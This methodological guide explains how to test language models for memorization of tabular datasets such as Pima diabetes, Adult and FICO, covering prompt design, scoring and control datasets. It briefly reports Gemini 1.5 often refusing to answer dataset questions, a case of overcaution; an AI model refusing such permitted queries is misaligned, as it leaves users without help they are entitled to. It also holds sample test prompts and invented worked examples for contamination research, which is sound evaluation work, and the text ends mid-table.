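One patient in the diabetes prompts of Bordt and colleagues is a 69-year-old woman who has had five pregnancies. Her glucose is 136, her blood pressure is 82, and her skin thickness, insulin and body mass index are all 0.0. A body mass index of zero is impossible, because the index is weight divided by the square of height. These zeros almost certainly stand for measurements that nobody took or recorded. OpenML's machine-readable entry gives 0 as the lowest value in six columns: preg, plas, pres, skin, insu and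 mass. The zeros in preg are different, because zero is an ordinary number of pregnancies.

The hosts' documentation on missing data is contradictory:

- OpenML's page repeats the donation notes, which give the missing values as "None". Its automatic count is also 0, because the cells are not empty.
- SCI2S's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, the page of a research group at the University of Granada, answers "No" to the question of missing values, and lists 0.0 as the bottom of the range for body mass, glucose and blood pressure.
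- UCI made its 2011 update after a user of the repository pointed out that some zeros were biologically impossible. The new text says that zeros very likely encode missing data, notes that the donors never stated this, and encourages readers to use their judgement and state their assumptions.
- The mlbench package offers two copies. One keeps the zeros. The other, PimaIndiansDiabetes2, replaces them in the same five columns with NA, R's mark for a missing value. Its manual page refers readers to works from 1995 and 1996, so statisticians had apparently dealt with the problem some fifteen years before UCI changed its page.

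A checker who relied on OpenML or SCI2S would mark a model wrong for giving the best available answer, which is that the dataset codes missing values as zeros. The record should therefore separate facts about the file from interpretation. It is a fact that the file has no empty cells and that five measurement columns contain zeros. The claim that the zeros stand for missing readings is an interpretation. It is close to certain for body mass, glucose and blood pressure, since no living patient could have a reading of zero, and slightly less certain for insulin and skin thickness, although mlbench treats them the same way. The record should mark this interpretation as probable so that scorers don't treat an answer of "none" as an invention, since a model could have copied it word for word from the notes.

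The choice affects other facts as well. Mean insulin is 79.8 in the notes and 80 in OpenML's own calculation, which includes the zeros, so whoever wrote the notes must have counted the zeros as readings. A model that reports a higher mean may have left them out, as an analyst should, so a question about the mean has to specify how to treat them.

The licence is not settled either. OpenML lists it as "Public" for dataset 37 and as a public-domain dedication, CC0, for the 2022 copy. mldata's *uci-20070111 diabetes* (2007), an older copy from the collection that comes with the Weka software, lists it as "unknown". None of these labels comes from the Institute, which owned the data. Each depends on what an uploader entered, so the record should not adopt the majority label. It should list the licence as unresolved, and the checker should not score questions about it.

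### A finished record

The record below is for OpenML's dataset 37. Above it, the checker would write the date and the downloaded file's checksum, size (768 rows by nine columns) and column headings in order. "Document only" in the last column means that the file cannot confirm the statement.

| Statement | Source | Version | Aliases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glucose column has the heading plas | OpenML's file | Dataset 37, version 1 | Glucose; glucose; plasma_glucose | Settled by the file |
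| The body mass column has the heading mass | OpenML's file | Dataset 37, version 1 | BMI; Body_mass_index | Settled by the file |
| The test result is tested_negative or tested_positive | OpenML's file | Dataset 37, version 1 | 0 or 1; no or yes | Settled by the file |
| Insulin is in mu U/ml | Donation notes at OpenML | Notes of 9 May 1990 | μU/ml | Document only |
| Every patient is at least 21 | Donation notes at OpenML | Notes of 9 May 1990 | None | Document and file agree |
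| The lowest body mass index is 0 | OpenML's file | Dataset 37, version 1 | 0.0 | Settled by the file |
| Zeros in plas, pres, skin, insu and mass mean missing readings | UCI's update at Win-Vector; R Documentation | UCI's page after 28 February 2011 | NA in PimaIndiansDiabetes2 | Probable; no statement from the donors |
| The data are in the public domain | OpenML | 2022 copy | Public; CC0 | Unsettled; mldata gives "unknown" |

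## Putting the questions to the model

Once the reference record is finished, the simplest way to question a model is to type into a chat window. This may be enough for a famous dataset, since GPT-4 correctly gave the occupations in the Adult dataset when asked one plain question. A missing answer is harder to interpret, because a model often leaves out things in reply to a plain question that it will state when asked differently.

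### What goes wrong in an ordinary chat

GPT-4 first answered that it had not seen the FICO credit data, but when Bordt and colleagues tried a better prompt, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the column names. The first answer was plausible because FICO released the dataset for a competition on explainable machine learning, and people can download it only after signing an agreement on its use.

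A chat model cannot look through its training data, so its statement that it has never seen a dataset needs as much checking as any other.

Other models fail to answer in other ways. In *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025) asked fifteen models about nine datasets. Google's Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information to answer, although the older Gemini 1.0 had passed the same tests. Ronval and colleagues attribute this to extra filters in the newer model. Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, wrote program code when they asked it to name a dataset. A checker who recorded such replies as missing knowledge would be measuring how a model responds to users rather than what it has learned.

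### Inside the conditioned prompt

The prompt that worked on FICO shows the model what a good answer looks like before asking for one. It opens with a system instruction, the text that sets a chat model's role ahead of the user's first message. In this case the instruction describes the model as an expert on tabular datasets, which will receive some of a dataset's feature names and must supply the rest. Then come five worked examples, each with a dataset's short name, its first column heading, and the remaining headings in order. The sixth entry has the same form but stops where the answer should begin:

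| Dataset | Heading given | Remaining headings |
|---|---|---|
| iris | sepal_length | sepal_width, petal_length, petal_width, species |
| adult | Age | WorkClass, fnlwgt, Education and 11 others |
| titanic-train | PassengerId | Survived, Pclass, Name and 8 others |
| uci-wine | target | alcohol, malic_acid, ash and 10 others |
| california-housing | longitude | latitude, housing_median_age, total_rooms and 6 others |
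| fico | RiskPerformance | (open slot) |

The model filled the slot with 23 names, from ExternalRiskEstimate to PercentTradesWBalance. With the seed, RiskPerformance, they make up all 24 columns of the file. Nobody could have worked out the exact names from the seed. For example, one heading shortens "public record" to PubRec (NumTrades60Ever2DerogPubRec) and another to PublicRec (MaxDelq2PublicRecLast12M), while NumTradesOpeninLast12M breaks the capitalization pattern with a lowercase "i" in "in".

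The prompt probably works because a language model continues text. After five entries that each go from a dataset's name and one heading to a full list, the model is far more likely to write another full list than an apology. The seed identifies the table that the short name refers to and starts the list.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a similar cue to study facts that models hold but fail to produce. It supplies only the first token of the answer (a word or part of a word). As a control, it also supplies wrong first tokens of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. A checker could apply this control by repeating the FICO question with a plausible heading that isn't in the file, such as CreditRating. If the model still gives the real names, the dataset's name was enough to retrieve them.

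The seed should be chosen carefully, because one heading can make others easy to guess. Anyone who sees "iris" and sepal_length can guess sepal_width and the two petal columns, whereas "adult" and Age give little clue to the other columns. The seed may also steer the model towards one copy of a dataset. The Pima diabetes table has the heading preg on OpenML and Pregnancies on Kaggle, so the seed should come from the copy that the reference record describes.

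### Why the examples come from other datasets

A model can learn from its prompt as well as from its training. If a prompt for Adult included a row with the occupation Machine-op-inspct, the model could copy the odd spelling, so its answer wouldn't show whether it remembered the spelling from training. But without examples, a chat model may not produce the list at all. Bordt and colleagues solved this by taking the examples from other datasets that they knew the model had seen, and called the method zero-knowledge prompting. The name overstates it slightly, since the prompt does reveal the dataset's name and one heading.

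The tests that prompt the model for sample rows use examples from Iris, Adult, Titanic, Wine and California Housing by default. When one of these five is being tested, the Pima diabetes table replaces it.

This precaution can fail when an example is a copy of the tested dataset under another name. Bordt and colleagues' Python package for running their tests, tabmemcheck, guards against this by comparing the tested file with the examples. When *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* used the package on a file called adult.csv, the package dropped its own adult-train.csv from the examples because the two files were similar. Someone who writes the prompt by hand has to do the same, for instance by leaving UCI's Adult out of the examples when testing Hahsler's copy.

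### The feature-names and feature-values tests

Bordt and colleagues' feature-names test applies the FICO prompt to any dataset. It gives the model the dataset's name and first column heading and asks it for the rest. The results were easy to judge because, as they put it in their follow-up, the wrong lists were clearly made up.

The feature-values test asks the model for a sample row from the dataset under test, not for the values each column can take. The prompt gives the dataset's name and all its headings, and shows a complete row from each of several other datasets. The testers then compare the format of the values in the model's row with the format in the file by hand. The most important check is that text entries are valid.

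California Housing, a table of housing locations, prices and incomes, shows what "format" means here. GPT-3.5 returned a row with a median housing age of 45.0 and an ocean proximity of NEAR BAY. This matches the file's format, which has a decimal point in ages and capitals for proximity. A model guessing from the headings could easily have written 45 and "Near Bay".

Passing this test is weaker evidence than it may seem. A sampled Adult row with the occupation Craft-repair contains one of the fourteen permitted values, but doesn't show whether the model could list the other thirteen. Larger samples help a little. For the diabetes, Adult and California Housing tables, over 99% of the individual values in the sampled rows also occur in the data. But almost any whole number between 17 and 90 would match in an age column, so the text columns deserve most of the attention.

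Since the feature-values prompt discloses every heading, a checker should run the names test first and start a new conversation for the values.

### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Bordt and colleagues ran both tests on ten datasets with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two models got the same result on every dataset:

| Dataset | Availability | Names | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Open | Known | Known |
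| Wine | Open | Known | Known |
| Kaggle Titanic | Open | Known | Known |
| OpenML Diabetes | Open | Known | Known |
| Adult Income | Open | Known | Known |
| California Housing | Open | Known | Known |
| Scikit Diabetes | Open, in a Python library | Known | Ambiguous |
| FICO | After signing an agreement | Known | Known |
| Spaceship Titanic | On Kaggle from 2022 | Not known | Not known |
| Pneumonia | Never released | Not known | Not known |

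The two failures make the other rows more convincing. Kaggle released Spaceship Titanic, an invented dataset, for a competition after the models' training data ended. Researchers have written about Pneumonia, a medical dataset, since 1997 without publishing the data. Both models received the same kind of prompt for these tables as for the others but did not produce the real headings, so the correct names in the other rows cannot have come from the prompt.

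The follow-up paper added three tables that were new to the models, and both models failed both tests on all of them. One of the three, ACS Income, is an especially good control because it resembles Adult by design, with columns for age, education, occupation and working hours, but has different headings. Familiarity with Adult did not let the models produce those headings.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and one was soon out of date. Bordt and colleagues repeated their tests on a later version, gpt-4-0125-preview, and found that it had learned the feature names and values of Spaceship Titanic. Ronval and colleagues also found signs of the dataset in GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and anyone testing a current model should assume that Spaceship Titanic is no longer a safe control.

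### Other ways of asking

The question can include some of the dataset's features as a seed. Ronval and colleagues asked for each dataset's features twice, once with only the dataset's name and once with a seed. The seeded question tended to elicit more features, but for one model and dataset it elicited none where the unseeded question had succeeded, so it is worth asking both. If only the seeded question works, the checker should report that, because the model needed part of the answer to give the rest.

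Asking directly is a better test of whether a model knows a column's permitted values than using a sampled row. Ronval and colleagues gave the model a dataset's name and one feature and asked for the feature's values. A second version added four rows from the dataset, chosen to leave out at least one value. The rows make the question easier to understand, but they also reveal some of the answers, so only the missing values count as evidence of what the model knows.

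Another approach is to show the model rows without their headings and ask for the headings. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* describes its test of GPT-4o on heart disease data this way. But the output in the paper looks more like that of tabmemcheck's standard test, which starts from the dataset's name and first headings, so GPT-4o may never have received any rows. Rows would make the test easier, because a model with some medical knowledge could infer columns for age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol from a row that begins 40, M, ATA, 140, 289. It could hardly infer that a later column is headed RestingECG, without a space or underscore. When rows are in the prompt, only the exact form of the less obvious headings gives much evidence that the model has seen the dataset.

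The question also works in reverse. Ronval and colleagues gave models a list of features, or four random rows, and asked which dataset they came from. tabmemcheck has a similar test that uses the first rows of the file. The answer is short and easy to compare with the record, but headings can reveal a dataset's subject, as they did for the survey of publishing workers. A model could reasonably guess "a credit risk dataset" from FICO's headings, so the checker should accept only the dataset's name.

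Not every model follows the pattern set by the examples. *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Datasets*, the package's PyPI page, warns that the method works for many models but not necessarily all. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation*, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B was given the first headings of Adult and, instead of the next one, replied that the list seemed to be cut off. It then described Adult as census data for predicting income and promised a fuller list of 15 features "excluding the target variable" (Adult has 14), but the reply as printed in the paper ends before the list begins. The paper scored this as 0% and noted separately that the model had recognized the dataset. The PyPI page recommends printing the model's replies as a sanity check, which can reveal recognition that the score alone misses, as in this case.

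### Temperature, repeated runs and reasoning

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, which makes answers easier to reproduce and suits questions with one right answer, such as a list of headings. Sampled rows need some variety, which requires a higher temperature. When Bordt and colleagues sampled rows from California Housing at very low temperatures, the rows clustered around the most common values, and at very high temperatures some fell outside the range of the real data. They used 0.7 for most of their sampling and found that moderate changes made no significant difference to the feature-values test.

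A single run at temperature 0 can miss an answer that the model would give on another occasion. Ronval and colleagues suggest running tests many times at a high temperature to catch such answers. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64% for 20 runs and 95% for 60.

Repetition also makes lucky guesses more likely. A guess with a 1% chance of being right on each run has a 45% chance of being right at least once in 60 runs. The checker should therefore choose the number of runs beforehand and report how many of them produced the answer. One success in 60 means little if the heading is short and guessable, but it would be hard to attribute to luck if the model had listed FICO's 23 names.

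Even a very large number of runs cannot establish that a model lacks a fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that in 7.2% of questions on average, the model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

Many current models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, which is often called thinking. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not state directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and for reverse questions, which give a detail and ask for the subject. Naming a dataset from its headings is a reverse question, and most datasets are obscure, so results with and without thinking may differ a good deal. A test of exposure should use thinking where possible, and the checker should record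 whether it was on.

### Search, files and code

Bordt and colleagues used GPT-4 without any way to look things up. Many current chat products can search the web, open files and run code, so a right answer may come from a lookup rather than from the model's memory. A model that searches for the occupations in the Adult dataset will probably find UCI's page and copy the list.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts the ways a search can spoil a test into three levels. At the mildest level, the address of a search result reveals the benchmark's name or a question's number. At the second, a page contains the passage the question was based on. At the worst, a page contains both the question and its answer. Even the mildest level can be serious for questions about a dataset's metadata, because a web address may include the dataset's name, which is the answer to a reverse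 question.

A test of exposure therefore has to be closed-book, with no search, files or other tools. Code execution needs to be off even without an internet connection, because a model that can run Python with scikit-learn installed can load the library's diabetes table in one line and read the headings and values. Disabling tools is more reliable than asking the model not to use them. The safest arrangement is to send the question through the developer's API without offering any tools, then check that the reply contains no tool calls. Uploaded documents and remembered conversations also have to be removed, since either could contain the codebook.

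An analyst testing a model's accuracy can leave its tools on. If she will use the model with web search, she should test it with web search, because she needs to know whether the answers she will get are right. She should still save the list of pages the model opened, because a match between its answer and her record is weak evidence of accuracy if both rely on the same page.

For either purpose, the notes on a test should include the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the temperature, the number of runs, the thinking setting, the available tools and the unedited replies.

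### Prompts for names, values and provenance

Feature names, values and provenance need separate prompts in separate conversations. If one message asks for everything, the model produces the values from text that includes its own list of column names, and an early mistake can affect later answers. The examples below are closed-book prompts for OpenML's diabetes table (dataset 37). The name "openml-diabetes" comes from Bordt and colleagues' prompts and helps distinguish the table from scikit-learn's diabetes dataset. A real prompt would have more worked examples.

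The prompt for names gives the first heading in the file:

```
Complete the last line with the remaining column headings,
in the order of the file.

iris | first: sepal_length | others: sepal_width, petal_length,
  petal_width, species
titanic-train | first: PassengerId | others: Survived, Pclass, Name,
  Sex, Age, SibSp, Parch, Ticket, Fare, Cabin, Embarked
openml-diabetes | first: preg | others:
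```

The record's columns are plas, pres, skin, insu, mass, pedi, age and class. A reply that begins with Glucose and BloodPressure would match the Kaggle headings instead, so the checker should note which copy the reply matches.

The prompt for values asks for the complete set, which the feature-values test does not:

```
Complete the last line with every value that the column can take,
spelled as in the file.

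iris | species | Iris-setosa, Iris-versicolor, Iris-virginica
titanic-train | Embarked | C, Q, S
openml-diabetes | class |
```

For numerical columns, a question about the unit or the lowest value works better than a request for a list.

Provenance has no fixed format to imitate, so the examples mainly serve to keep the answers short. Each question should ask for one fact:

```
Complete the last line with a name only.

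iris | Who collected the measurements? | Edgar Anderson
adult | Who extracted the records? | Barry Becker
openml-diabetes | Who donated the patient records to UCI? |
```

The answer in the record is Vincent Sigillito. Asking for a person's name is a better test than asking for the owner, because a model could guess that a national diabetes institute owned data on diabetes.

Background text in the prompt can also reveal or misstate a dataset's provenance. In a different experiment, on predicting diagnoses, Bordt and colleagues introduced the diabetes data by stating that the Institute collected them in 1990. A provenance question after that sentence would only test whether the model could repeat it. The year is also wrong, since UCI received the records in 1990 and the study that Bordt and colleagues cite for the dataset dates from 1988.

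All three prompts push the model to answer, which suits a test of exposure but not one of accuracy. A model that cannot identify the donor will probably fill the last line with somebody's name. The analyst should therefore leave out the seeds and examples, ask the question in her own words, and add that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, since that is a better result for her than an invented name.

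## Scoring the answers

The scoring rule depends on the purpose of the check, and the checker should settle it before reading any replies. For example, UCI's page for *Differentiated Thyroid Cancer Recurrence* (Borzooei and Tarokhian, 2023), a dataset of 383 patients, lists a column headed "Hx Radiothreapy". "Hx" is medical shorthand for "history", and the second word is a misspelling of "radiotherapy". If a model gives the heading as "Hx Radiotherapy", the answer is good enough for an analyst who wants to know what the column contains, but a script that looks for the column under that name will fail. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's training data included the dataset learns very little from the answer.

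### Matching a reply with the record

Exact matching accepts only the same string of characters. Normalized matching first converts both strings to a common form, usually by changing them to lower case and deleting hyphens, underscores, full stops and spaces. Matching by meaning accepts any expression that refers to the same column, value or fact. For the heading "Hx Radiothreapy", the three rules give these results:

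| Reply | Exact | Normalized | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hx Radiothreapy | Match | Match | Match |
| hx_radiothreapy | No | Match | Match |
| Hx Radiotherapy | No | No | Match |
| Previous radiation treatment | No | No | Match |
| Radiation dose | No | No | No |

An accuracy check can accept a paraphrase if the analyst only needs the meaning. A check for whether the model has seen the table should look for the exact misspelling, because a model with some medical knowledge could produce "Hx Radiotherapy" without having seen the table but would be unlikely to guess the swapped letters.

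Normalized matching is a sensible default for names, since copies of a dataset often differ in punctuation. It turns education-num, education.num and EducationNum into the same string. It also discards evidence of exposure, such as the odd lowercase "in" in FICO's NumTradesOpeninLast12M, so a researcher testing for exposure should also record the exact-match result.

Some tests use edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. "Radiothreapy" is two changes away from "Radiotherapy", so a rule that allows two changes would give the guessable spelling the same credit as the misspelling. The choice of rule may affect published results. Ronval and colleagues required exact matches when models completed rows, whereas Bordt and colleagues had used edit distance. GPT-4 failed more of the tests under the stricter rule, but the prompts also differed,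 so the matching rule may explain only part of the gap.

Matching answers by meaning needs a judge, and *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) used GPT-4 as the judge in a study of seven text datasets. The study gave a model the start of a dataset entry and asked it to finish the entry. GPT-4 was shown a few examples that people had labelled, then decided whether the result was an exact copy, a near-exact copy or neither. One exact copy or two near-exact copies among ten entries counted as contamination. GPT-4 reached the same verdict as two human experts on all 14 parts of the datasets when GPT-4 had written the completions, and on 13 when GPT-3.5 had. In the one disagreement, the experts saw near-exact copies that GPT-4 missed.

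The experts applied the same one-or-two rule, so their agreement with GPT-4 shows only that GPT-4 can replace a human reader. A separate experiment supports the rule better. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets it had shown no sign of having memorized, and it then reproduced at least one entry from each exactly.

A person can judge a list of column names in a few minutes. If a model does the judging, it should be a different model from the one being tested, which might accept its own mistaken association as a match.

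### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the returned names that are right. Recall is the share of the record's names that the model returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A table of loan applications has 15 columns. The prompt gives the first heading, which leaves 14 to recover, and the model returns 15 headings, of which 12 match after normalization. In Python, the calculation is:

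```python
import re

def norm(name):                        # "Education-Num" -> "educationnum"
    return re.sub(r"[\s_.:-]", "", name).lower()

truth = {norm(n) for n in reference}   # 14 headings
reply = {norm(n) for n in returned}    # 15 headings
right = len(truth & reply)             # 12

precision = right / len(reply)         # 12/15 = 0.80
recall = right / len(truth)            # 12/14 = 0.86
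f1 = 2 * right / (len(reply) + len(truth))   # 24/29 = 0.83
```

The heading in the prompt counts neither as an expected name nor as a returned one, since the model only has to repeat it.

Precision matters because a model can raise its recall by listing everything a loan table might contain. If it returned 40 headings and only the same 12 were right, recall would still be 0.86, but precision would fall to 0.30 and F1 to 0.44.

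The analyst should look at precision and recall separately because three invented headings may crash her script, while two missing ones may lead her to omit data she needs. She can score a column's permitted values the same way, provided the record shows whether a placeholder, such as the question mark in Adult's Occupation column, counts as a value.

F1 is less useful for measuring exposure, because it gives "age", which is easy to guess, the same weight as "fnlwgt". The researcher should report which names matched and whether they were in the file's order. If all orders were equally likely, the chance of putting 12 names in the right order would be about 1 in 479 million. Some orders are more likely, because identifiers tend to come first and the value to predict last, but a long list in the right order is still hard to guess.

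### How much the model could have guessed

Twelve right answers out of 14 show little about exposure if the model could have reached 12 by thinking about what loan tables usually contain. To measure this, the checker asks again without naming the dataset. The new prompt describes the table's subject, purpose and number of columns, and gives the same first heading. In the invented example, the model now gets 5 headings right, and 4 of them were also right before:

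| | Right without the dataset's name | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the dataset's name** | 4 | 8 |
| **Wrong with it** | 1 | 1 |

Four headings were right both with and without the dataset's name and one was wrong both times, so these five give no evidence about the effect of the name. Of the other nine, eight were right only with the name and one was right only without it. If the name made no difference, each of the nine would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of eight or more heads in nine tosses is (9 + 1)/2⁹ = 10/512, or about 0.02.

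This calculation is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Silvestri and colleagues use to compare a model's answers with those of simple guessing methods. They count a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.01, so this one would not qualify.

Even 0.02 overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes the column names are independent, like coin tosses, when headings in one table tend to share a style. A model that writes "loan_amnt" for the loan amount will probably abbreviate other headings in the same way, so several become right or wrong together. The all-or-nothing lists that Bordt and colleagues found are an extreme form of this. If the nine headings formed three independent groups, the probability that all three would favour the dataset's name by chance would be 1/8, or 0.125.

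Golchin and Surdeanu made the same comparison with text. One of their entries, from a set of sentence pairs called WNLI, is about a dog that chases a cat up a tree. When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 reproduced the second sentence exactly, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence in its own words. Golchin and Surdeanu measured the overlap between the completions and the real text, and called a dataset contaminated if naming it raised the overlap significantly. With a measure of shared wording, this method matched the experts' judgments on 13 of 14 parts for GPT-4 but only 7 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which is no better than chance. Overlap can rise significantly even when a reader would not call any completion a copy.

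They argue that only contamination can explain an improvement, because the two prompts differ only in the name of the dataset and its part. This claim is too strong for tables, because a name such as "heart-disease" reveals the subject, and a model that knows the subject can guess better headings. The description in the second prompt therefore has to include everything that the name reveals.

A good description can cause the opposite error. A model that has memorised much about Adult may recognise it from "US adults, whether they earn more than $50,000" and answer partly from memory, which would make the baseline too high. A small gap between the two prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model was not trained on the dataset.

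### A dictionary rule for automatic scoring

Ronval and colleagues wanted to score replies from many models automatically, without a human or a second model as judge. Their rule works as follows:

1. Take the words of the expected answer, such as all the feature names of the dataset.
2. Look up each word in an English dictionary and set aside those that it lacks.
3. If there are any such words, search the reply for them. One is enough to count as a hint of contamination.
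4. If the dictionary contains every expected word, count a hint only if all of them appear in the reply.

The reasoning is that a model is unlikely to produce a word like "fnlwgt" by accident, whereas ordinary words appear in many replies. Ronval and colleagues use the rule for text but not for numbers, and a model passes a test if the rule finds a hint at least once. They also limit replies to 16 tokens for naming a dataset and 256 for listing its features, so that a rambling answer is less likely to include the expected words. For completed rows they use a simpler rule that requires every missing value to appear exactly.

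The dictionary rule can rank replies in the opposite order from recall. In the loan example, a reply that got 12 of the 14 headings right would not count as a hint if all 14 were ordinary English words. If one of the 14 were an odd abbreviation, a reply that got only that heading right would count.

The rule can also produce false positives, because it treats every word outside the dictionary as hard to guess. The published algorithm doesn't split compound headings, so it would count "sepal_length" as an unknown word, even though the heading is easy to guess from the name "iris". "Hx", an abbreviation that doctors use every day, is presumably missing from an ordinary English dictionary too, in which case the rule would flag "Hx Radiotherapy", the guessable version of the thyroid heading.

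A checker can reduce these errors by replacing the dictionary with a short list of unusual strings that she draws up before questioning the model. She can then remove any string that the model also produces when the prompt doesn't name the dataset. She also needs to remove any headings that the prompt reveals, because the model could pass by repeating them.

Silvestri and colleagues object that the rule reduces exposure to a yes-or-no flag and cannot show how strong the evidence is. Reporting a count of the odd strings in the reply would partly address this objection and would take no extra work.

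Ronval and colleagues tested 15 models on nine datasets. Five of the models were closed (three from OpenAI's GPT family and two versions of Google's Gemini). Eight, including Meta's Llama models, had public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but undisclosed training data. The other two, T0 and GPT-J, had public weights and public training data. Seven of the datasets were long-established, such as Adult, Iris and Titanic, and the other two, Spaceship Titanic and the thyroid table, were more recent.

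All the closed models and most of those with public weights gave much of the datasets' metadata correctly, while T0 and GPT-J gave little or none. A contamination score between 0 and 1, based on all the tests, ranged from 0.60 for Gemini 1.0 to 0.01 for T0. Ronval and colleagues conclude that larger and more closed models are more likely to be contaminated. But their hardware could run only the smallest versions of the open models, so the study cannot really separate the effect of size from that of openness.

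In tests by Ronval and colleagues, GPT-4 recognised Spaceship Titanic, although Bordt and colleagues had found no knowledge of it in the versions they first tested. The difference probably comes from the model rather than the scoring. Ronval and colleagues used gpt-4-0125-preview, and Bordt and colleagues, who scored answers differently, later found the dataset's names and values in the same version.

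### Control datasets

None of the 15 models showed any knowledge of the thyroid table. Ronval and colleagues take this as a sign that their approach is unlikely to produce false positives, but it is weak evidence. Three tests of metadata knowledge on 15 models give 45 results, and a rule with a 5% false positive rate would produce no false positives in 45 independent results about one time in ten (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10). The evidence is weaker still because these results all concern one table and so are not independent.

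The table may not have been new to every model. Ronval and colleagues describe it as released long after the training cut-off of any language model, but UCI received it on 30 October 2023, and Meta gives December 2023 as the cut-off for the pretraining data of Llama 3.1, one of the models tested. Two months on a single website may not have affected the model, but the table was not strictly a control for it. The table has now been public for three years, so it is unsuitable as a control for current models.

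A control should also resemble the suspect dataset, as ACS Income resembles Adult. Testing a model on a table with plain headings reveals little about how easily it could guess the headings of a table full of abbreviations. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, wrote their own controls to solve this problem. They studied text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question in everyday language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They suspected that GPT-3.5 had seen the usual benchmark, Spider, a public collection of databases and questions from 2018.

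They built ten databases by hand, called the collection Termite, and locked it with a password to keep it out of search engines and future training data. They made it similar to the 20 Spider databases they used:

| | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Columns per table, on average | 5.46 | 5.56 |
| Column names with abbreviations | 10% | 12% |
| Compound column names | 63% | 51% |
| Masked names that GPT-3.5 restored | 33.4% | 13.2% |

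For the last row of the table, Ranaldi and colleagues took the SQL commands that create each database, removed the data and hid a quarter of the column names in every table. They then asked GPT-3.5 to fill in the missing names and counted only exact matches. GPT-3.5 could work out some names from the table's name and the remaining columns. Its 13.2% on Termite is a rough measure of how often such guessing succeeds, and so a baseline for judging its 33.4% on Spider.

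Scores varied widely between databases. GPT-3.5 restored every hidden name in two Spider databases and none in six others. On Termite its best results were 44% and 40%, so a score of 40% on a single database could come from either collection. If each database counts as one observation, the gap of 20 percentage points between the averages is only about twice its standard error. The gap is reasonable evidence that GPT-3.5 had been trained on Spider, but it doesn't show whether the model had been trained on any particular database.

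Databases matched on size and style can still differ in other ways. Several Termite databases have Italian names, such as farmacia (pharmacy) and voli (flights). If their column names are partly Italian too, they would be harder for GPT-3.5 to guess for reasons unrelated to exposure.

GPT-3.5 also translated questions more accurately on Spider than on the other collection, scoring 90% against 74% on easy questions and 49% against 28% on hard ones. On the hardest questions, it scored 31% in both collections. Ten people who knew SQL found the two collections about equally difficult, which makes exposure to Spider a more likely explanation for the gap on the easier questions.

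*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models by rewording benchmark questions in up to ten increasingly different ways and testing six models on them. On Spider, every model's accuracy fell by more than 10 to 15 percentage points on the most heavily reworded questions, while accuracy hardly changed on BIRD, a benchmark from 2023. BIRD is an imperfect control, because it differs from Spider in more than its age and may also be in the models' training data. Rewording can also change a question's meaning. People judged just over 85% of the rewordings of 100 sampled Spider questions equivalent to the originals. That share did not vary systematically with the degree of rewording, so changes in meaning do not explain why accuracy kept falling as rewording increased.

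Poorly matched controls are a general problem in this field. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran statistical contamination detectors in 335 evaluations, and the detectors were correct in only 201 (60%). One detector gave false positives when the comparison data differed in kind from the suspect data, and another lacked the statistical power to work on benchmark-sized datasets. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) argues that these two failures are distinct, although researchers usually report them together. The detectors do not ask about metadata, so the 60% figure does not apply to a datasheet check, but both problems do. A control with plainer headings than the suspect table makes exposure look more likely than it is, and a single table with 14 headings may be too small a sample to show anything.

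Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, go further and argue that data from after a model's cut-off cannot give a sound false-positive rate. New data differ from old data in topic and style. Even a well-matched control only shows how the model answers about other tables. A sound test would have to show how the same model would have answered about this table if its developer had left it out of the training data, and nobody outside the developer can retrain the model to find out. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with court cases over training data, where the standard of proof is high. Controls can still help a researcher who only has to decide whether to trust a benchmark, particularly if she has several.

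With 19 controls of the same kind, for example, she could count how many more names the model gets right for each table when the prompt gives the dataset's name, then rank the suspect table among the 20. If it were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. Each table counts once, so it doesn't matter that names within a table depend on one another. The hard part is finding 19 comparable tables that the model cannot have seen. Silvestri and colleagues made one synthetic table as a control, and their test flagged none of the six models whose results they list for it.

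Zhang and colleagues also describe a sound method for data that nobody has published yet. The owner adds a random identifier, such as a nine-digit number. A model that has not seen the data, directly or through a copy, has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking that number first among all possible nine-digit numbers. A dataset's creators could put such a number in the datasheet or the file. The misspelling "Radiothreapy" works similarly by accident, but nobody drew it at random from a known set of spellings, so the chance of guessing it can't be calculated.

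### Provenance, one claim at a time

An answer about provenance can include claims about who made the dataset, when and from what source, how they chose the sample, and the dataset's licence. The checker marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by the record.

Suppose a model gives the following account of the thyroid table (the answer is invented, but the entries from UCI's page are real):

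| Claim | UCI's page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
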